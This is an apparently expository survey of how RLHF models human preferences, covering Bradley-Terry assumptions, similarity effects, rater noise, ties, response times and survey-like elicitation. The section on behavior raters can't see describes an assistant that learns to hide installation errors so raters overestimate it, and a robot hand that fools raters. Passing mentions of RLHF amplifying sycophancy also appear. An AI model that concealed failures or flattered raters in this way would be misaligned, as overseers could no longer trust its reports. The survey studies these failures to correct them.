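Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C 80% of the time, then A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. This holds whether raters judge by partial return, regret or bootstrapped return. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call the corresponding condition for pairs Luce's Product Rule. If people's answers break this rule, no set of scores can make the model fit them.

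### Luce's axiom and Thurstone's normal noise

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that each option then has a positive number *v*, and people choose it with probability *v* divided by the total for all options. Setting *v* = exp(β · R) gives the Boltzmann rule. When people only ever compare two options at a time, the axiom requires only that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C.

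Louis Thurstone's 1927 model instead describes a mental process. Each option produces an impression equal to its true score plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the stronger impression. In his version closest to Bradley-Terry, the noise is normally distributed. Replacing it with double exponential noise makes the model match Luce's rule exactly. If A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, A beats C 95.4% of the time under the normal curve and 94.1% under Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. Telling these predictions apart would take more than a thousand answers about A and C. The curves differ more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, C beats A about once in 600,000 answers under the normal curve and once in 9,800 under the logistic one. A careless answer about such a pair therefore distorts a normal fit more.

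### Nearly identical segments

Suppose two clips from the delivery game show the same drive, except that the van collects one more coin in A⁺ than in A. The coin adds 1 to the score, so at β = 1 the model predicts that raters prefer A⁺ 73% of the time. But almost everyone who notices the coin should prefer A⁺.

A higher β would fix this pair but make the predictions for other pairs worse. Suppose B is a very different drive that raters find exactly as good as A, so they split evenly between the two. If the model predicts that raters will choose A⁺ over A 99% of the time, it must also predict that they will choose A⁺ over B 99% of the time, even though A⁺ differs from A by only one coin.

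He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, trace this objection to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. In a version by the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shop owner then brings out a second bicycle that is the same as the first but has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony.

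The psychologist Amos Tversky compared a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small bonus, and a trip to Rome. In his model, elimination by aspects, people pick a feature at random, favoring more valuable ones, and reject any option that lacks it. Features that both options share therefore don't affect the choice. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give Paris and Rome unique features worth 1,000 each and the bonus a value of 1. Paris with the bonus then always beats plain Paris, but it beats Rome only 50.02% of the time (1,001/2,001).

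Experiments show the same pattern. The table gives predictions for three sets of results that He and Natenzon describe, with the third preference in each comparison predicted from the other two.

| Choice | Two observed preferences | Third, if odds multiply | Third, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rectangle is larger | 85%, 50% | 85% | 67% |
| Lotteries, one slightly improved | 95%, 50% | 95% | 78% |
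| Lotteries, one slightly worsened | 96%, 50% | 96% | 67% |
| Mating calls, chosen by female frogs | 63%, 84% | 90% | 69% |

In the rectangle experiment, prison inmates in Michigan compared one rectangle with two slightly smaller ones of equal area. They picked the larger one 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they differed. The difference in area was the same, but the logistic model needs a β about 2.4 times as high to fit the first result as the second.

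He and Natenzon study a formula that allows for this by dividing the difference in value by a distance between the options:

P(A ≻ B) = F[(u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)].

Here *u* is the value of an option, *d* measures how different two options are, and *F* is an increasing function such as the logistic. With the logistic function, this is equivalent to having β fall as the options become less alike. One reason to expect this is that a rater who misjudges something two clips share makes the same mistake about both, so the error cancels.

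They prove that the formula can fit a set of choice probabilities exactly when those probabilities are moderately transitive. That is, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then the probability that A beats C is higher than the smaller of those two probabilities, or all three are equal. The Bradley-Terry model requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the two. A review they cite found that people often satisfy the moderate condition but frequently violate the stronger condition.

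Ignoring similarity can distort the learned reward. Suppose that avoiding a detour is worth three coins, but raters see detours only in pairs of very different drives, where they pick the better drive 75% of the time. They see coins only in pairs of nearly identical drives, where they pick the one with the coin 99% of the time. Fitting both with a single β of 1 gives the coin a value of log 99, or 4.60, and avoiding the detour a value of log 3, or 1.10. The agent will then take the detour to collect one coin. The risk of this distortion is highest in projects that mix closely matched clips with unrelated ones.

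### Preferences that form a cycle

A rater who judges different pairs by different features can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. For example, a rater might compare deliveries by how long they take, but by the number of coins when the times differ by only one step.

| Drive | Steps | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

B beats A and C beats B on coins, because the difference in time within each pair is too small to matter. But A beats C, because the difference in time over two steps is large enough to notice. If each of these preferences holds 80% of the time and the training data include all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the drives equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. If the data leave out A against C, the best fit ranks C highest and predicts that C would beat A 94% of the time, although the true rate is 20%. The learned reward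 therefore depends on which pairs the project shows to raters.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cycles among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, but the evidence that individuals produce them is mixed. Birnbaum (2010) looked for the cycles that one rule of this kind predicts for choices between gambles, and the data did not confirm them. The review that He and Natenzon cite also found only a few exceptions to the weakest form of transitivity, which rules out cycles. Violations of the odds rule caused by similarity seem much more common.

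Pooled answers can form a cycle even if no single rater's answers do. If three raters rank the drives A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. One approach Raheja and Pochhi describe is to drop the reward function and look for a policy whose behavior raters prefer at least half the time to that of any other policy.

### Careful and careless raters

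Raters who agree on what is good can still differ in how reliably they pick it. Suppose a household robot can scratch furniture (reward −1) or break a vase (reward −4). Each comparison pairs a clip of one of these accidents with a clip that has no accident. A careful rater with a β of 2 and a careless rater with a β of 0.2 each give half of the answers.

| Accident | Careful rater prefers no accident | Careless rater prefers no accident | Pooled | Difference inferred from pooled answers |
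|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 88.1% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| Vase | 99.97% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.69 |

Breaking the vase is four times as bad as scratching a piece of furniture, but the pooled answers make it only 1.8 times as bad. To show the true ratio, the pooled preference for keeping the vase intact would have to be about 98%. The careful rater's preference can't exceed 100%, so the careless rater's errors hold the average down to 84.5%. If the robot has to choose between scratching three pieces of furniture and breaking the vase, it should scratch the furniture, which does 3 units of harm instead of 4. Under the learned rewards, three scratches count as 2.76 and the vase as 1.69, so the robot breaks the vase.

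No single β can correct this, because changing β rescales both differences equally. A separate β for each rater does in this example, because each rater's own answers imply a ratio of four. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their formula, a cruder correction that works only if careless raters guess at about that rate.

*PEBS* (2026) points out that the standard loss discards each rater's identity, so the resulting reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. It adjusts the reward scale for each rater and pulls each adjustment toward the group's average. This partial pooling helps when some raters have given only a few answers, which would otherwise produce extreme estimates.

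*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows a negative parameter for raters who consistently give reversed answers, perhaps because they misread the instructions, so the program can use their answers instead of discarding them. But reversing the sign of every rater's parameter and of the whole reward function leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we need some reason from outside the data to believe that most raters are not reversed.

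### Pairs that invite mistakes

A rater who is usually careful may still fall for certain questions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β to reduce the influence of cognitive biases. A language model estimates the probability D that the recorded answer reflects a bias, and the program sets

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))],

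where θ is the point at which β falls to one half and *k* controls how sharply it falls.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10. An answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When two responses have equal scores, each answer pulls on the fitted difference in proportion to its β. If three biased answers favor one response and a single unbiased answer favors the other, the biased answers have a combined pull of about 0.14 against 0.95. The fitted difference then favors the unbiased answer's choice, whereas a fixed β would favor the majority's.

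Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. Each pair contained a correct response and a biased one, and the simulated raters preferred the biased response three times out of four. On a dataset of about 29,000 questions, the untrained language model answered 42.4% correctly. Training with any fixed β reduced accuracy to about 1.8%, while training with the variable β raised it to 67.6%. When the raters split evenly, accuracy was 47.9% with a β of 1 and 82.7% with the variable β.

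Every fixed β failed, which is unsurprising because the model treats raters' errors as noise around their true preferences. With any positive β, it assumes that raters pick the better option more than half the time, so it must rate the majority's answer as better even when a bias has misled most raters.

The method depends on how well the judging model detects each bias. Compared with training on a fixed β, it raised the rate of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for four biases that it detected less than 55% of the time. Because the questions had known right answers, some of the gain may have come from the model's ability to answer them as well as from its estimates of human error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences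 risks paternalism. That risk seems greater in tasks without a correct answer, which the experiments did not cover.

### Ties and "can't tell"

Standard RLHF counts a tie as half a preference for each segment, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for ties. Two older extensions add one:

- **Rao and Kupper (1967)** assume that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold τ. The probability of preferring A is then the logistic function of the score difference minus τ.
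- **Davidson (1970)** makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that this version obeys Luce's axiom, while Rao and Kupper's does not.

The treatment of ties affects the estimated size of the difference. Suppose 60% of answers prefer A, 10% prefer B and 30% are ties.

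| Treatment | Estimated score difference |
|---|---|
| Half a preference for each segment | log(75/25) = 1.10 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.30 |
| Davidson | log(60/10) = 1.79 |

All three imply that A is better. They would also lead to the same policy if they shrank every difference by the same proportion, but some pairs produce many more ties than others. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from fitting rewards with a tie model, but none of its datasets included ties marked by people, so it doesn't show which treatment matches real raters.

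Both extensions predict more ties as two scores get closer, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out. This fits ties that mean "equally good", but a rater may also call a tie, or answer "can't tell", because the clips are too different to compare. Savage's bell can help separate these cases. If adding a coin to one clip breaks the tie, the clips were probably close in value; otherwise, they were probably hard to compare.

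Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers. This avoids treating a rater's confusion as a judgment that the two options are equal, but it also removes the difficult comparisons from the data. The β that fits the remaining answers may be too high for the pairs that raters struggled to compare.

### Response times

The time a rater takes to answer can indicate how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a barrier at +*a* for option A or −*a* for option B. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate equal to the difference in reward, so clear choices tend to be faster. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that this model reduces to Bradley-Terry if one ignores the response times. The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of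 2*a* times the reward of A minus the reward of B, so β is 2*a*. More cautious raters have higher barriers, which makes them slower and more reliable.

With *a* = 1, the model gives these predictions, with time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in reward | Better option chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Raters almost never err when the reward difference is 3 or 6, so their choices barely distinguish the two, but their average response time is half as long at 6. Response times could therefore help where comparisons are least informative about the size of a reward.

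*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proves that, under a linear version of the model, one measure of the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* answers. In data from an experiment where people chose between earlier and later payments, using response times improved predictions and changed the estimated preferences.

*ResponseRank* (2025), which applies the idea to reward models, reviews further evidence that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, but warns that the relationship is complicated. In RLHF, a slow answer may reflect a distraction or a confusing video. A fast one may come from a careless rater, whose preference would look strong if the program compared response times across raters.

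### How much harm a wrong noise model does

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, adversarially chosen biases in behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human.

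The logistic curve helps explain how both can be true. If raters prefer A 99.9% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is 6.9, and at 99.99% it is 9.2. A change of 0.09 percentage points in behavior moves the estimate by 2.3, and closer to 100% the same change can move it by any amount. Between 5% and 95%, a change of one percentage point moves the estimate by at most about 0.21. Very lopsided pairs are therefore poor evidence about the sizes of rewards.

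*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the program had an accurate model of how the person deviated from rationality, it could correct for the deviation, and it sometimes learned more than it would have from a rational person. The simulated people acted in an environment, and some looked only a few steps ahead, so the size of the effect may not carry over to comparisons.

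*Sign-SZPO* (2025) tests the effect of the curve's shape alone. When simulated raters did not follow the assumed curve, methods that relied on it inferred distorted rewards, and some trained slowly or erratically. The paper's own method was robust because it uses only the sign of the estimated difference between two policies, not its size. A related method that used the size still learned useful behavior because the sign remained correct, but its training was less stable. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy on preferences without assuming a known curve.

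Training can also magnify small errors in the reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point about language models, which developers usually train to increase reward while staying close to their original behavior. Suppose two responses are equally likely before training and an error gives one of them an extra reward of 0.1. Its share rises to 52.5% at an optimization strength of 1 and to 95% at a strength of 30. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that optimization increases an unwanted behavior when that behavior is overrepresented among high-reward responses. Collecting more answers from the same raters reduces random error but does not remove a shared bias that produces this pattern.

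### The case for keeping the logistic rule

The evidence against the Bradley-Terry model does not favor another fixed curve. Thurstone's normal curve also predicts that A⁺ beats B as often as it beats A, and has the same problems with cycles and pooled raters. For ordinary preferences, the two curves are so close that replacing one with the other would change little.

The logistic rule is also easy to fit. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss has no misleading local minima, and a single wrong answer contributes a gradient of at most β with respect to the fitted reward difference. When a model can fit each pair freely, the segment that most raters prefer gets the higher score even if the true curve isn't logistic. The sizes of the differences are less reliable, and they matter when an agent must weigh several small harms against one large one or decide whether to gamble.

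Most of the remedies keep the logistic curve and change only β or add a term for ties. But a program can't choose a β for every pair from the answers alone, because the answers depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward. It needs other evidence about reliability, such as how similar the clips are, how long the rater took or who the rater was. The rater's identity is often the easiest to collect, since a project only has to store it with each answer, but the project also needs enough answers from each rater to estimate their reliability.

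## What raters see, notice and remember

The preference models in the earlier sections assume that the rater judges the same segment the program stores. The program records every state and action, but the rater only watches a short video. A rater can miss what happens off camera, give some moments more weight than others, or choose an answer for the effect it will have on the agent. These departures are systematic, so changing β does not correct for them.

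### Behavior the rater can't see

Amodei and colleagues reported an early example in 2017. A simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters sometimes approved videos because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal model of such raters. The rater sees observations *o* and forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced them. If G is the total reward of a trajectory, the rater's score is the expected total under this belief:

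S(o) = Σ B(trajectory | o) · G(trajectory).

The logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as before. Lang and colleagues point out that this is still reward-rational choice. The choice set contains two observations instead of two trajectories, and the grounding function maps each observation to the rater's belief. The standard model is the special case in which the rater sees both trajectories in full.

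In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then has to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, and the rater considers a hidden failure slightly worse than a visible one. In one version, the installation succeeds half the time. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA, and the rater thinks the two are equally likely.

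| What happened | True total reward | What the log shows | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | An error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Only the drivers | −2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | Only the drivers | −2 |

With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns the scores in the last column as if they were true totals. An assistant that shows its errors averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 under both the true and the learned totals. One that hides them has a true average of (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but a learned average of (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

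More suspicion helps only if the rater becomes very suspicious. Let *p* be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure and *r* the extra penalty for hiding one, which is 1 here. The ambiguous log scores 1 − p · (5 + r). Hiding a failure gives the higher score whenever this is above −4, which means p < 5/(5 + r), or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the log conceals a failure therefore still teaches the assistant to conceal failures.

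Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a total of 1. But the rater scores stopping at −4.4 and trying with visible errors at −2.5 on average, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this **overjustification**, in which the agent gives up reward to avoid looking worse than it is. They call the first problem **deceptive inflation**, in which the agent gains by making raters overestimate it. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any worse policy that standard RLHF prefers to the truly optimal one shows at least one of these two problems.

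### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

If the program is given the rater's belief, it can include that belief in the formula. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which standard RLHF always produced a suboptimal policy. The corrected version produced the optimal policy in three of the simulations, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

The correction can fail because different reward functions can produce the same answers, even when the rater's belief is known. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the rater's answers determine only the average of their total rewards, which is 11. Total rewards of 1 without suppression and 21 with it fit the answers just as well, and an assistant trained on those rewards would suppress its errors.

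Usually the program doesn't have the rater's belief as an input either. The score of −2 for the ambiguous log could come from a suspicion of 50% and a hiding penalty of 1, or from a suspicion of 25% and a penalty of 7. Under bootstrapped return, the program could compare clips with the same last state to separate the reward from false beliefs about the future. Here the unknown belief is about the events in the clip, so the program needs other evidence of what the rater thinks happened. A project could also pay for some comparisons in which raters see everything.

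Specifying a probability for every possible trajectory is unrealistic, and people probably don't form such beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by the reward for that feature. The rater evaluates the same sum with the same rewards, but uses the feature strengths they believe are present. If the program knows that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute the approval to grasping the ball rather than to holding a hand in front of it.

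This version also covers raters who see everything but can't assess it, such as someone judging a mathematical proof they can't follow. The program can recover the reward when the rater's beliefs vary enough to distinguish the features. Suppose a rater cares about both grasping the ball and grasping it gently, but believes every grasp is gentle. Their answers reveal only the sum of the two rewards, so the program can't infer how bad a rough grasp would be.

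Nobody has a list of the features a rater uses. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list works if a linear formula translates it into the rater's features in a way that matches the rater's beliefs, and if the substitute beliefs vary enough. They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. The work is theoretical, and the proposal depends on an AI model representing a person's false beliefs as well as what is true.

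### Moments that count more than others

Even a rater who sees the whole clip may give some steps more weight than others, whereas a sum of rewards weighs them all equally. Psychologists have evidence that people don't judge their own experiences by adding up the moments. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial contained more pain in total, but most people chose to repeat it. Their judgments seemed to depend mainly on the worst moment and the end.

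Neglecting duration would do little harm in standard RLHF, where both clips have the same length. Raters who give extra weight to the peak or the end could still prefer a different clip as a result. But the participants were judging their own pain, and someone watching a robot for two seconds may judge differently.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, cite Kahneman's later work as a reason to learn the weights from raters' answers. Their segment score is

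S(A) = Σ wₜ · rₜ,

where the reward rₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step *t*, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, estimates both. If all the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the standard model.

The researchers compared the clips themselves, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset. They fitted three models to the same answers and trained agents on the resulting rewards. The table shows average scores over four datasets in each group, with success rates for the robot arms.

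| Tasks | True reward | Standard model | Rewards that depend on history, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arms | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The advantage was large in the mazes and small for the robot arms. The model with equal weights used an older type of network, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of the weights. In the clips that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights rose sharply at critical events, such as a four-legged robot turning toward the goal or flipping over.

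These results show that the standard model fails to capture something in the researchers' answers, but they don't establish that the missing factor is uneven attention. In one maze example, the human rater preferred the robot heading the right way, while a program that summed the true rewards did not. Regret and bootstrapped return also predict that preference. The learned reward rose as the robot approached the goal, as a state value would. A flexible model can absorb the rater's expectations without anyone noticing.

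The agent receives only the rewards rₜ, not the weights. A flip with a reward of −1 and five times the usual weight contributes the same amount to a clip's score as a flip with a reward of −5 and the usual weight, but the agent will avoid flips much more strongly in the second case. Which reward is right depends on whether the rater considers a flip that bad or merely notices it more, and it may not be possible to tell which from the answers alone.

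In a separate experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 300 comparisons to turn two backflips in a single jump when its reward could depend on history. An agent whose reward depended only on the current step did not, because such a reward can't count rotations. This is a limit of the reward function, not the rater's memory. History-dependent rewards fit reward-rational choice without any change, because Jeon and colleagues define reward for whole trajectories.

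### Simulated raters

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test methods on programs that imitate raters. Before 2021, these programs mostly gave perfect answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a set of flawed ones, each with a single departure from perfect judgment by summed reward:

- One makes errors according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.
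- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One skips a pair if neither clip contains enough reward.
- One calls a tie if the sums are close.
- One is "myopic" and gives more weight to the end of the clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the rater answered correctly but often did poorly when the rater sometimes preferred the worse clip. With a four-legged robot, results were better when the rater could declare ties or skip pairs than when it had to answer every question. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips may make a trivial difference look important, even if the choice is correct.

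The myopic rater multiplies the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip, so later steps count more, the reverse of ordinary discounting. In a 25-step clip, the last ten steps get 70% of the total weight, and the first step counts 8% as much as the last.

Suppose a robot knocks over a glass on the first step of one clip, for a reward of −5, and makes a minor mistake on the last step of another, for a reward of −1. The myopic rater scores the clips −0.4 and −1. With β = 1, this rater prefers the first clip 65% of the time, whereas the standard model predicts 2%.

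How much this distorts the learned reward depends on how the program cuts the clips. If it cuts them at random, broken glasses appear at the end about as often as at the beginning, and the program can still learn that they are worse than minor mistakes. If every clip shows a complete attempt at the same task, the early stages always get little weight, and the agent may learn to be careful only at the end.

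Researchers continued to use simulated raters of this kind, and *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, includes the myopic one among its test cases. Simulated raters help show which flaws a method can tolerate, but they are a poor guide to how often people have those flaws. Kim and colleagues found that human raters frequently disagreed with a program that chose by summed reward.

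A grounding function can represent the myopic rater by mapping a clip to a probability distribution over remembered versions of it, in which each forgotten step is replaced by a blank with zero reward. If the rater always remembers the last step, remembers the one before it 90% of the time and so on, the expected reward is exactly the weighted sum. Extra weight on the worst moment is harder to represent, because the reward function determines which moment is worst. The grounding then has to change with the reward, as it does when a model adds optimal behavior after a clip. If a crash in one clip makes the rater look for near misses in the other, each clip's score depends on the other clip, and a grounding function that maps each clip separately can't represent that.

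### Answering to teach

Raters usually know that an AI system will learn from their answers, so they may ask themselves which answer would improve the system instead of which clip is better.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people change their behavior when they train an AI. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

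The participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less (p = 0.01). The two groups treated fair offers alike. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

People in the training group could have been rejecting unfair offers to get better ones themselves later. A second experiment therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected more unfair offers. Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average.

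The group has since reported five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change in behavior persisted after the researchers told people that their decisions were no longer training the AI. Telling raters that their answers won't train a model may therefore not be enough to get their ordinary preferences.

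None of these participants compared clips, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. But the motive applies there too and may explain why the rater for Montezuma's Revenge favored clips of exploration.

Suppose a household robot always crosses a rug its owner wants it to avoid. The owner compares two clips. In one, the robot crosses the rug smoothly. In the other, it tries to go around for the first time and bumps into a table. The owner may dislike the second clip more but choose it to encourage the robot. A standard program would then learn that bumping into the table is less bad than crossing the rug. Once the robot reliably goes around, the owner may choose the first clip instead, and no fixed pair of scores can explain that change.

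Reward-rational choice can represent the owner if the options are the two answers rather than the two clips. The grounding function then maps each answer to the behavior the owner expects from the robot after it learns from that answer, much as the off switch stands for what the robot does next. But this expectation depends on the owner's theory of how the robot learns and on the answers already given, so the program can no longer treat judgments as independent, and the usual training loss doesn't apply.

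### Comparisons as survey answers

Raters may also answer according to the instructions they received. The delivery-game experiments showed that changing only the question can shift people's answers toward partial return. RLHF projects often go much further and tell raters what counts as good behavior. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines human judgments. They also compare it to content moderation, because the results determine what a system may produce.

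Their evidence comes from OpenAI's public documents since 2017, not from an experiment with raters. They argue that current RLHF projects fall short of several basic standards for surveys. Survey researchers must define the population they want to describe and check that a question measures what they intend. An RLHF project may choose its raters, instruct them and discard their disagreements without reporting enough for outsiders to judge what the answers represent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe preference modeling as an act of survey design.

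The same formula applies when raters are given instructions. If they follow the instructions faithfully, they choose as if they had the instruction writer's reward function, and the program learns that function. The preference for an upright robot in the Ant task, for example, is not evidence that the raters themselves cared about posture. If raters interpret an instruction in different ways, there is no single reward function to recover.

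*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to question whether raters always have a preference to measure. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time, which suggested that they had no stable opinion. Other people weigh real considerations but form a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on what comes to mind.

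If a rater chooses each of two clips half the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores the clips as equally good, whether the rater considers them equal, has no view, or switches between judging speed and judging safety. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a probabilistic model can reasonably describe a preference that varies with legitimate considerations. They object that it doesn't separate such preferences from answers that reflect no preference, or from effects of wording and presentation order.

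They tested how much this matters in two datasets of people's judgments about AI conversations and harmful content. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would tend to cancel out, so the inconsistent answers must have been skewed in some direction. The change doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, because filtering also changes whose values the data represent. Inconsistent answers may also be more common for questions about harm than for a choice between two clips of a van.

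Researchers can expose unstable answers by repeating some pairs on different days, rewording the question and swapping the left and right clips. Suppose raters with no preference choose the left clip 70% of the time. If the newer agent's clip is always on the left, the estimate will include a false advantage of log(70/30), or 0.85, for that agent. Randomizing the sides averages out this effect. These checks can't detect a rater who consistently answers a different question, for example by always judging speed when the question is about safety.

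Reward-rational choice can model a rater with no view by setting β to zero for that pair, and a "no opinion" button would add an option to the choice set. The formalism does not cover a habit of choosing the left clip, because the answer then depends on the clip's position on the screen and not on the reward of any behavior.

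## Language models, where the segment is one response

In language-model training, a rater usually compares two responses to the same prompt. The prompt and any earlier conversation form the state *x*, and a whole response *y* is a single action. Each segment therefore has one step, and both start in the same state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the standard procedure. The model then trains to increase the learned reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behavior.

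In this setting, partial return and regret lead to the same training loss, but the number the reward model learns has a different meaning under each. The difference matters once a conversation has several turns.

### The same loss for reward and advantage

Let g(x, y) be the number that the reward model assigns to response *y*. If the rater chose y₁ over y₂, the loss for that answer is

loss = log[1 + exp(−(g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)))].

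This is the Bradley-Terry loss for segments of one step. The best-fitting g is the reward r(x, y) if raters judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage A*(x, y) if they judge by regret. In both cases, comparisons within a prompt determine g only up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. The code fits the same network to the same kind of data and does not record which score the raters used.

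The score affects which response the raters choose. Suppose a user asks who won the football final without saying which kind of football. The assistant can guess, with an even chance of being right, after which the conversation ends. Or it can ask which sport the user means and give the right answer on the next turn. A right answer has a reward of 4, a wrong answer 0, and the delay −1.

| Response | Reward now | Q* | A* |
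|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 on average | 2 | −1 |
| Ask | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return prefer the guess 95% of the time, while raters who judge by regret prefer the question 73% of the time. The same program will therefore train an assistant that guesses or one that asks, depending on how the raters judge.

If every conversation ended after one response, Q* would equal the reward and the two scores would always agree. For a self-contained math problem, it makes no difference whether g is a reward or an advantage.

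### The discount-factor argument

Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting g as an advantage makes better sense of how developers train chat assistants. Their examples include ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the dialogue system Sparrow. The developers fit g to comparisons of responses and then train the model to give responses with a high g, one turn at a time. The argument runs as follows:

1. If g is a reward, the best response maximizes g(x, y) + γ · V*(x′), where x′ is the conversation after the user's reply and γ is the discount factor.
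2. Training each response for a high g alone leaves out the second term, which amounts to setting γ to zero.
3. People use these assistants in conversations of many turns, where one response affects the next, and the developers don't explain why later turns should count for nothing.
4. If g is the optimal advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns. The response with the highest g is then the best one for the whole conversation, and no assumption about γ is needed during training.

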